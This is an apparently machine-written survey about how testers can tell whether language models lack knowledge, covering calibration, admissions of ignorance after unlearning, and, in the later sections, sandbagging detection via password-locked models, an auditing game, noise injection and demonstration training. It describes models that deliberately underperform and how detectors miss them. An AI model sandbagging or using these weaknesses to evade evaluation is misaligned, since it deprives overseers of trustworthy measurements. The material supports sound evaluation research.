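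The tester can estimate a model's confidence from its answer probabilities, from how consistently it answers when the question is reworded, or from its stated certainty. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared all three on 29 models, using factual questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Most of the models were overconfident. The estimates that accounted for inconsistency between rewordings were the best calibrated.

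### What a label for ignorance adds

Computing the ECE takes only the model's confidence and an answer key, so building a model with known gaps doesn't help with the calculation. But a model can have an ECE of zero without being able to tell which answers it knows.

A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40 will get about 70 right. If it states 70% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, although it should have been nearly certain on the 60 it knew and 25% confident on the rest. A tester who knows which answers were guesses can compute the error separately for each group, and will find that the model was 30 points underconfident on the questions it knew and 45 points overconfident on those it guessed.

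AUROC would expose this model without any label for knowledge. The model's confidence never varies, so it cannot rank right answers above wrong ones and scores 0.5. But lucky guesses distort AUROC too. Suppose a second model knows the same 60 answers and states 100% confidence on those and 25% on its 40 guesses. This is ideal, because 10 of the guesses are right. But those 10 get the same confidence as the 30 wrong ones, so the model's AUROC for predicting correctness is only about 0.93, even though its AUROC for predicting knowledge is 1.

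A tester who knows that a model lacks a fact also knows how confident it should be on each question. If a deprived model is asked whether Pac-Man came out in 1979, 1980, 1981 or 1982, it should give each year about 25%, unless its remaining knowledge makes one more plausible. If it puts 90% on one option on every such question, it will be right a quarter of the time and have an ECE of 0.65. With ten options, its confidence should fall to 10%, whereas a model with knowledge of the date should stay close to certain. When some options are easier to rule out, the model's average confidence should match the no-knowledge baseline instead of 25%.

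Labels for what a model knows can't be used to test its calibration if they depend on its confidence, because the test would partly compare that confidence with itself. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a fact as known only if the model chooses it over an "Unknown" option with high enough calibrated confidence. This suits their purpose, which is to select facts for removal.

The label matters most for admissions of ignorance. An answer key cannot mark "I don't know" right or wrong, so the ECE usually leaves such replies out. Twins allow a simple measure:

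admission gap = (share of "I don't know" replies from the deprived model) − (share from the intact model)

The tester asks both models the same questions and tells neither to hide anything. The gap is zero for a model that refuses to discuss the topic whether or not it knows about it, and for a model that never admits ignorance. A gap near 1 means the replies closely track what the model knows, provided the tester has ruled out traces of the removal.

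A well-calibrated model may still not admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) constructs a theoretical model that is calibrated by design. When asked about a fact missing from its training data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer follows the question in the underlying text distribution, and otherwise picks evenly among the possible answers. If "I don't know" never appears in that distribution, the model always guesses. With four possible answers, it is still calibrated even though it guesses wrong three times in four.

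### When the model still believes it knows

A model may still believe it knows a fact after the fact has been deleted. Similarly, a person can be sure they know an actor's name and then fail to recall it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which draws on psychological research, notes that this feeling of knowing depends partly on how familiar the cue is, not only on how well the attempt to remember is going.

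Language models seem to have something similar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, to look for features that respond to only one group. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", and the same two also separate known from unknown films, songs and cities.

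These features influence whether the model admits ignorance. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost every question, including one about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. They acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know or fail to recall an attribute of one it does.

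Unlearning could therefore leave a model in the state that Ferrando and colleagues produced artificially. If a developer removes one fact about a famous person, the model still recognizes the name, so it may give a plausible answer in place of the missing fact. That answer would be confident, false and sincere. A lie detector should not flag it, but a calibration test should count it against the model.

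A tester could use invented people to check whether a model admits ignorance because it lacks a fact or because the name is unfamiliar. The tester would train one model on five facts about each person, a second on only the first four, and a third on nothing about them, then ask all three about the fifth fact. If the second model admits ignorance much less often than the third, its admissions depend more on whether the name is familiar than on whether it knows the fact. None of the works discussed here has run this experiment.

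A model may also distinguish known from unknown material without expressing the difference in words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studies a model trained on classical Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet it used more expressions of doubt when answering questions it knew than questions it didn't, because it had learned to use them as a rhetorical convention of classical texts. A tester who counted these expressions as admissions of ignorance would have wrongly concluded that the model knew less about the questions it knew.

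### How often unlearned models admit the gap

*Unlearners Can Lie* reports the most direct test of whether models admit ignorance of a topic after unlearning it. It compares nine unlearning methods on the biology topic from WMDP, mainly using Zephyr-7B. One method trains the model to refuse, three scramble its activations (including RMU), and five are forms of gradient ascent (including NPO).

The researchers asked about 1,200 free-response questions, with and without a reminder to refuse when unsure, and used a list of typical phrases to detect refusals. They checked the list against GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 4,000 replies. About 88% of the replies the list flagged were refusals, and the list caught 91% of all refusals. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know. They counted the refusal as stable if the model said yes or refused again.

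| Model | Refused when first asked | Refused and kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU made the model much worse at answering the questions but no more likely to admit that it didn't know the answers. With the original model as the intact twin, the admission gap is about minus half a percentage point. Refusal training produced many admissions, but the model abandoned more than half of them after one follow-up question. With ReVa, the paper's own method, the model kept about three-quarters of its admissions. It also answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original, so it was not simply refusing everything.

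A model passes the follow-up question by answering "yes", so one that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would look consistent. A tester could ask, half the time, whether the model does know the answer, so that the consistent reply is "no". In a longer test with reworded follow-ups, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions with a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". Models trained with gradient ascent chose it often. To test whether this was honest abstention, the researchers replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. After unlearning with NPO, a second model, with 8 billion parameters, chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of questions and the weather sentence on 71.1%, so it evidently preferred option E whatever the text. The original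 model chose them on 12.1% and 2.4%.

In another check, the researchers moved the extra option to a random position. NPO then chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The NPO version of Zephyr had also lost the ability to follow instructions, scoring 0% on the paper's test. Its choices on such questions are therefore hardly evidence about its beliefs.

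The ReVa model's admissions of ignorance depended heavily on how the question was asked and mostly disappeared in multiple choice. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for how often it chose "I don't know", 3.2% and 7.2%, but both are far below its 60.9% refusal rate on open questions. Its accuracy on the ordinary four-option questions was 30.6%, down from 64.7% before unlearning, so it lacked most of the answers in this format too.

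### Is a model that hallucinates dishonest?

*Unlearners Can Lie* calls a reply about removed material dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the removed knowledge, makes something up, or expresses uncertainty and then drops it when asked again. The paper defines dishonesty this broadly because an invented account of a drug's risks may harm a user whether or not the model believed it, and "I don't know" would have been safer.

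But the definition combines failures that a test of honesty needs to separate. If a model correctly states a fact it was supposed to forget, and believes it, the model is being honest and the unlearning has failed. A model that invents something to fill a gap is not lying, whether it believes the invention or is bluffing.

Inconsistency is harder to classify. A model with 25% confidence in each of four answers can reasonably say "I don't know" and then choose B when pressed. A model can also change its reply because it tends to agree with the user. Neither case shows that the model believed something other than what it said. Of the nine methods, refusal training comes closest to producing real lies, though the denials may be an automatic response learned in training. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 71.1% before this training and 70.7% after.

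If a tester scored a lie detector using the paper's "dishonest" replies as examples of lies, the detector would appear to have missed a lie whenever it correctly classified a sincere hallucination as honest.

### Training the admission spoils the test

Models rarely admit their new gaps. Training them to do so may improve them for users, but it makes them less useful for finding out whether models notice their own ignorance. If the training covers the removed topic, a model can learn to say "I don't know" whenever that topic comes up, and it would give the same replies if it still had the knowledge.

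ReVa has this problem because it trains the model toward a refusal direction on the removed topic itself. Its developers derived that direction from an RMU model's activations on 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain. The questions came with a strong instruction to admit uncertainty. The 60.9% refusal rate shows that this training often works, but not that the model detected a gap in its knowledge by itself.

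The paper includes a useful control, though it is presented as a test of whether ReVa needs RMU. The researchers applied the same kind of training to the original model, which still had its biology knowledge. That model then refused only 1.7% to 2.7% of the questions, and its accuracy stayed at about 64%. ReVa therefore did not simply teach the model to refuse the topic. The refusals depend on something RMU did, which could be removing the knowledge or scrambling the activations. Running ReVa on a model that never learned the biology would help separate the two, because that model would lack the knowledge without having had its activations scrambled.

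Developers now teach models to admit ignorance as part of ordinary chat training, so a test cannot exclude every kind of such training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The developers wrote questions from documents in the training data and rewarded the model for answering those it had the knowledge to answer and abstaining on the others. This made up about 3% of the model's reinforcement learning. They based the demonstrations of when to abstain on the model's own attempts, because a model's knowledge is specific to each version.

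Removing facts from such a model after this training would be a demanding test. The training would have rewarded it for answering questions on the removed topic, because it could answer them then, so it would have to detect that its knowledge had changed. For a fairer comparison, the tester could train both twins to admit ignorance only on unrelated subjects, then check whether the deprived twin also admits ignorance on the removed topic.

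*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) links ignorance and admission more closely than this evidence allows. It reasonably defines successful unlearning as leaving the model as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without the fact. But it then treats refusal as the sign of success, on the grounds that an assistant that doesn't hallucinate refuses when it doesn't know. This assumes the behaviour that an admission test is supposed to measure. RMU's refusal rate of 1.4% shows how unreliable refusal can be as a sign of unlearning.

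### Confidence in models whose training facts are known

Researchers have begun to study hallucination and confidence in models whose training facts they control, though usually to answer other questions. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on simple statements that relate a subject to an object, such as an album to one of its tracks. Because the researchers knew every statement in the training data, they could distinguish three causes of a wrong answer: the model never saw the fact, saw it but didn't memorise it, or memorised an error in the data.

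Even after many passes over the smallest dataset, the largest model got about 5% of the taught facts wrong. On facts held out of training, every model was wrong at least half the time. Longer training kept improving the models' recall of taught facts but eventually made them worse on held-out ones.

Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to recognise wrong answers. In preliminary experiments, the detectors did better when they were given the model's answer than when they had to predict from the question alone whether the model would get it right. Predicting from the question alone is closer to testing whether a model has information about its own knowledge.

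Their main finding was that errors were harder to detect in larger models. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. This measure depends on how common errors are, because precision does, although the paper says otherwise. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If half the answers are wrong, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are wrong, 30% of its flags are correct, though the detector is just as good. Larger models make fewer errors, so this effect could explain some or all of the apparent decline in detection. AUROC would avoid the problem.

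These detector results cover only facts the models had been taught, so they concern failures of memory. Hron and colleagues also had held-out facts, so they could have tested the detectors on facts the models had never been taught and compared the results.

Cohen and colleagues measured calibration in their pairs of models trained with and without names. After 20 billion tokens of training, the expected calibration error was 0.104 for the ordinary model and 0.076 for the one trained without names. But the questions came with a passage containing the relevant information, so the result shows calibration on reading comprehension, not how confident the model trained without names would be on questions it has no means of answering. Li, Zeller and colleagues suggest using LittleLearner for controlled tests of calibration and abstention, but leave those tests for future work.

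*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) also compares models with known exposure to whole tasks, to learn whether prior exposure interferes with teaching a model to state its confidence. One model had seen the test tasks in training, including some of the examples used to calibrate it, while the researchers held 15 tasks out of another model's training. A similar design could test whether a model is less confident on tasks it has never seen.

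*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) comes closest to testing calibration on removed knowledge. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, chosen from twelve cities, and then made the models unlearn 48 of these facts. For comparison, he trained other models without those 48 facts. He measured the log-probability each model gave the correct city in nats, where a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

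Every unlearned model gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did. On GPT-2 Small, the correct city's average log-probability was −9 nats for the never-taught model and −33 and −36 nats for two models unlearned with NPO. Part of this drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the correct city for people that no model had learned about. Subtracting this damage leaves a drop of 8 to 10 nats. The smallest total drop, about 8 nats, was for RMU on the other model, Qwen3-0.6B.

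An unlearned model of this kind is a poor standard for how confident a model that lacks the knowledge would be, because it avoids the right answer instead of guessing. On a four-option question, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the three wrong answers has 33% confidence and is never right. Its expected calibration error of 0.33 would look like ordinary overconfidence, even though the removal caused it.

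The never-taught model was not ideal either. An even spread over twelve cities would give each one a log-probability of −2.5 nats, far above the −9 that Kaleem measured. He does not discuss this, but the model had probably learned to name a city confidently for anyone, because it had been trained on 60 other people until it named their cities almost perfectly. A tester who knows that a model is ignorant therefore knows how confident it should be, but the model may still be badly calibrated.

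Kaleem cites *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) as finding the same avoidance, but the figure he quotes is evidence of the opposite. Yang and Yeung compared 820 unlearned versions of small models with models retrained without the removed facts. Some versions seemed adequate on the phrasings used in training, but on new phrasings their loss on the removed facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them. A lower loss means a higher probability for the right answer, so these versions still had some of the knowledge. Other results agree with Kaleem, as gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss well above the retrained model's level.

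A tester should measure confidence on phrasings that neither the teaching nor the removal used. The tester also needs more than one never-taught model for comparison. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, although the models' knowledge had not changed. Averaging over several never-taught models would give a steadier reference, and the spread between them would show how large a difference in confidence must be to exceed the normal variation between training runs.

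## Telling models that cannot answer from models that will not

Researchers assume that a model is trying when they test its calibration, but they can't assume this when they test for sandbagging, because they need to find out whether a low score reflects what the model can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour because the tester has to compare the score with the model's ability, which may be unknown. Researchers therefore build models whose ability they know. Many of these models hide an ability they have, but hardly any have been shown to lack one.

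### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models on the same questions with and without a password in the prompt. The models learned to give good answers when the password was present and to imitate the answers of a much weaker model when it was absent. One locked model with 7 billion parameters writes good programs with the password in its prompt, but without it programs about as well as a model with 1 billion parameters.

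A model can possess an ability without exhibiting it. Here, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does not itself supply the ability. For example, the prompt can tell the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. A password is an arbitrary string that carries no information about the task, so if adding it raises accuracy, the model already had the ability.

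Unlocking a model with its password proves that it has the ability, but not that it underperforms on purpose when locked. It may be following a learned reflex, unaware that it could do better. Dingeto read the right answer from a locked model's activations, but that does not show whether the model was underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) place their own locked models somewhere between models that have not been prompted well and models that scheme.

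Some sandbagging models may come closer to underperforming knowingly. Taylor and colleagues made one, Tarun, by telling a model to underperform and then training it to do so without the instruction. Tarun sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes and was easier to catch. In a commentary on the work, Taylor and Bloom describe a similar model, Willow. Further training had made its sandbagging less obvious, but it was not ready in time for their experiment. Cooney and colleagues used a related method to make a model that sandbags on mathematics and mentions its underperformance in its chain of thought. It underperforms only in English, so switching to another language works like a password.

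The reflex objection matters more for detectors meant to detect an intention to deceive than for those meant to detect retained ability. A locked model is a valid positive case of retained ability, whatever it understands about itself. But it may have no intention to deceive, so a detector of that intention may be right not to flag it.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest to test sandbagging detection. A red team built five models, and a blue team that didn't know how they were made had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with a trusted reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not with the other four.

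A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given its password, and by a statistically significant margin. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model it came from on any test in the game. The red team could also give any model distracting habits. To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, with evidence that the referee found clear.

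After an easier trial game, the teams played a final game in two phases. The table shows the probability the blue team assigned to each model having sandbagged on at least one test.

| Model | What the red team had built | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests, imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
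| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of the reference model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes. It correctly classified only Oak out of the five models, and this was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's performance on reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. The team's report recommended deploying only Cedar. Some of the team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded probabilities above 90%.

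Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it on a weaker model's outputs. Prompts meant to draw out hidden ability often helped the benign models more than Cedar. Deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one transcript of Claude solving a problem from a test, then measured the change on the rest of that test. Cedar improved so much that the team correctly changed its verdict. The team also cleared Maple. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test, and it lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%. It finished with two of its five verdicts correct. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration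 would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

Training on one demonstration restored the full ability of both sandbaggers on the tests where they had hidden it. But it also raised the science score of Baobab, a benign model, by ten points, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Training on a different test was less reliable. It often brought out the hidden ability of Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did almost nothing for Oak's hacking score.

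Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants an accurate score can train every model on a demonstration, regardless of why its score rises. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. The final game had one blue team and five models, so it can't give reliable error rates for any method, but it shows how easily benign models can be mistaken for sandbagging ones.

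### The benign model that the rules excluded

Taylor and colleagues write that they would not have needed the five-point limit if they could reliably verify that a model had lost an ability. Without that check, they could not rule out that a benign model with a lower score had accidentally learned to underperform in certain conditions. Because of the limit, the red team left out the hacking test for Baobab and Maple, whose scores on it had dropped by about ten points after fine-tuning.

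As a result, the blue team never had to judge a model that had really lost an ability. Evaluators will face this case in practice. If a developer removes knowledge of dangerous biology from a model and it then scores at chance on a biology test, the evaluator has to decide whether the removal worked or the model still has the knowledge but is withholding it.

Yew partly fills the gap. It was weak and not sandbagging, but the blue team gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. However, Yew had the same weaknesses as the reference model, and no knowledge had been removed from it. A model with its knowledge of one topic removed would do well in general and badly on that topic, as a selective sandbagger like Oak does, so it is a harder negative case than Yew.

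A future game could replace the five-point limit with a requirement for evidence. The red team could submit a benign model with any loss on a topic if it gave the referee a record of what it had filtered from the training data. For an unlearned model, the referee could ask for the result of a relearning test, although this would support a weaker label.

Password-locking needs a weak model to copy, so the red team could also train the intact twin to copy the deprived twin's answers on the removed topic. Both models would then make similar mistakes, the deprived twin because it lacks the knowledge and the intact twin because it is locked. The deprived twin should go through the same fine-tuning, without the password examples. None of the works discussed here has done this.

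### Clues in the wrong answers

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes their solution, a multiple-choice test. Someone who can't answer should score at chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser would get ten or fewer right less than once in a thousand tests.

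Sandbagging models often don't score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot study that instructed small models to underperform. None of the twelve conditions produced a score significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B instead answered E or F 58% of the time, which lowers a score without requiring the model to know which answers to avoid.

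In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare artificial weakness with genuine weakness. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a smaller model's answers. By adjusting how strongly the training applied, they could bring its score on multiple-choice reasoning questions to within about two points of a chosen target. But at the strongest settings, up to 97% of its new errors fell on one letter, whereas none of the ordinary models they tested chose the same letter for even 30% of its answers. Correcting for the preferred letter recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

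Other comparisons gave mixed results. The smaller model failed mainly on hard questions, while the artificially weakened one also failed many easy ones. But when people sorted the two models' reasoning errors into categories such as faulty method or miscalculation, the distributions matched. Gan and colleagues also found that someone who knows about the letter check can defeat it.

These clues could all produce false alarms on a model with removed knowledge. A model that never learned virology should fail easy and hard virology questions alike, as the artificially weakened model tended to do. The NPO-unlearned model that chose option E regardless of its text would fail the letter check. Unlearning can also push a model below chance by training it away from the right answers, which would be evidence of a poor removal rather than a decision to underperform. Gan and colleagues used a smaller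 model as their example of real weakness, but that model can't reveal these errors because its weakness isn't limited to one topic.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add random numbers to a model's weights and see whether its score rises. Noise should rarely help a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. They measure

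improvement ratio = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

taking the best result over 100 noise levels in each of five trials. Models doing their best had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, while sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. A password-locked Mistral model reached 3.12 on WMDP. In another test, Mistral Large read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did well at arithmetic, and solved only two-thirds of 30 problems. With the right amount of noise, it solved them all.

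Later results were weaker. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tests where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 on those where they performed well. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in one experiment with a password-locked model.

Tice and colleagues compared sandbagging models with the same models at full strength, so they did not test how the ratio behaves in a model that is weak but not sandbagging. In principle, noise should lower the intact model's score, raise the locked model's and leave the deprived model's near chance, because the deprived model has no hidden ability to release. But the formula takes the best of 500 noisy results, and some will be high by luck.

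The effect can be large. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has an expected score of 25%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The best of 500 independent guessers would score about 38%, or 1.5 times the expected score. That ratio is higher than several that Tice and colleagues found for sandbagging models. Noisy copies of one model give overlapping answers, so the actual effect would be smaller. It would still matter more for a weak model than a strong one, because a 13-point gain multiplies a score of 25% by 1.5 but a score of 75% by only 1.17.

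A tester can correct for this by choosing the best noise setting on half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half. The deprived model's score should then fall back to about 25%, while a locked model that noise has unlocked should keep most of its gain. Running the corrected test on several deprived models would show how often it still gives a false alarm.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) disabled selected parts of a model instead of adding noise everywhere. They measured how strongly the outputs of its attention heads (the separate units that make up attention in each layer) varied together across 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a prompt to sandbag. Under the sandbagging prompt, connections within groups of related heads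 became sparser in all four models they tested. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads, and reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

Rewording the honest instructions changed the connections less than the sandbagging prompt did, so the change is not just an effect of different wording. It could still come from being told to answer wrongly. A deprived twin could test this, because it can follow the same instruction without hiding anything. If its connections changed in the same way, the change would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Switching off the heads would be more informative, since it should not raise the twin's score above chance.

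### Training on a correct demonstration

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single good demonstration often restored most of a locked model's ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

But training can teach as well as reveal. The change in a model's score can be written as

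gain = *R* + *T* + *F*

where *R* comes from ability the model was hiding, *T* from what the demonstration teaches, and *F* from better use of ability that was never hidden, such as following the answer format. For a locked model, all three can be positive. For a deprived model, *R* is zero. If *T* and *F* are the same for both, the locked model's gain minus the deprived model's gain equals *R*. An unlocked intact model is a worse comparison, because its score may already be too high to improve much.

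Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, and one demonstration raised it by about 35. If the password released everything Oak was hiding, the other roughly 22 points came from *T* and *F*. An auditor who attributed the demonstration's whole gain to sandbagging would then overestimate the hidden ability almost threefold. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the one in the demonstration, and benign models also improved dramatically.

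Some of the gain in Taylor and colleagues' experiments also came from selection. The blue team trained the model for many passes over the demonstration and kept the version that improved most on the test. As with noise, this favours lucky results. Using separate questions to choose the version would avoid the problem.

Greenblatt and colleagues have better evidence that training can reveal ability. They trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that is often wrong, and the locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B. The extra accuracy can't have come from copying Llama-7B's answers, so the models must have drawn on ability they already had.

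The table lists the predicted result of each test on questions about the removed topic. None of the works discussed here has run the full comparison.

| Test | Intact model, trying | Intact model, locked | Model trained on filtered data | Shallowly unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | High score | Low score | Low score | Low score |
| Password | No change | High score | No change | No change |
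| Noise | Score falls | Score may rise | Score stays near chance | Score may rise |
| One demonstration | Little change | Large gain | Gain only from teaching or format | Large gain possible |

The last column could easily mislead a tester. Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with shallow unlearning may accidentally create a sandbagging model. One example is the RMU model that regained most of its biology score after training on five unrelated examples. Researchers have also used circuit breaking to make password-locked models harder to unlock.

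A large gain in such a model is a sign that it has the ability, but not that it chose to hide it. The tester should therefore take examples of inability from a model that was trained on filtered data or has passed a relearning test.

Demonstration training may also work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model could perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Locked models do not plan this way, so the training's success on them is weaker evidence that it would work on models that might.

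### Skills are harder to remove than facts

Training on demonstrations works differently for facts and skills. A fact is a particular piece of information, such as the year Pac-Man came out, while a skill is a procedure that applies to new problems, such as long division or finding a flaw in a program. For independent facts such as dates, training on demonstrations is the same as the relearning test, so a large gain on dates that were not in the training data suggests the model already knew them.

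A demonstration of a skill can help with every similar problem, so a gain after one is harder to interpret. Most of the auditing game's tests measure skills, as do many tests of dangerous abilities. How much a model can learn from one demonstration depends on what it already knows. LittleLearner, the model trained on elementary-school text, gained nothing on harder mathematics from three worked examples in its prompt, but a model that has lost only one step of a procedure might recover it from one example.

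In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, recovering hidden performance took hundreds of demonstrations on MMLU but only one on programming. They suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, so each example carries much less information than a whole program. This explanation is simpler than supposing that hidden facts take more demonstrations to recover than hidden skills.

Skills are also harder to remove cleanly than facts. A developer can list a set of dates and filter out the sentences that state them, but programming draws on arithmetic, logic and ordinary reading, and a model may rebuild the missing skill from these parts. Removing the parts too would make the model weak at many other things, and a detector could then succeed by recognising general weakness, as it could with LittleLearner. Lee and colleagues' models that lost multiplication and division but kept addition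 and subtraction are closer to what a tester needs, though their task was very simple.

Greenblatt and colleagues built an artificial task that would suit this purpose. They defined 32 simple functions on short strings of digits and trained models with 18 million parameters to apply several in a row. Without the password, the locked models treated 16 of the functions as if they did nothing. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, so slow recovery alone does not show that a skill was missing.

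A tester could add a third model, trained from scratch only on the weak answers, which would never have learned those 16 functions. The tester could then give all three models the same demonstrations and compare how quickly the locked models recover the skill with how quickly the third model learns it. If the third model needed far more demonstrations than either locked model, recovery speed would be a usable test for that task. If it needed about as many as the model locked from the start, the tester could not use speed to distinguish a hidden skill from a new one.
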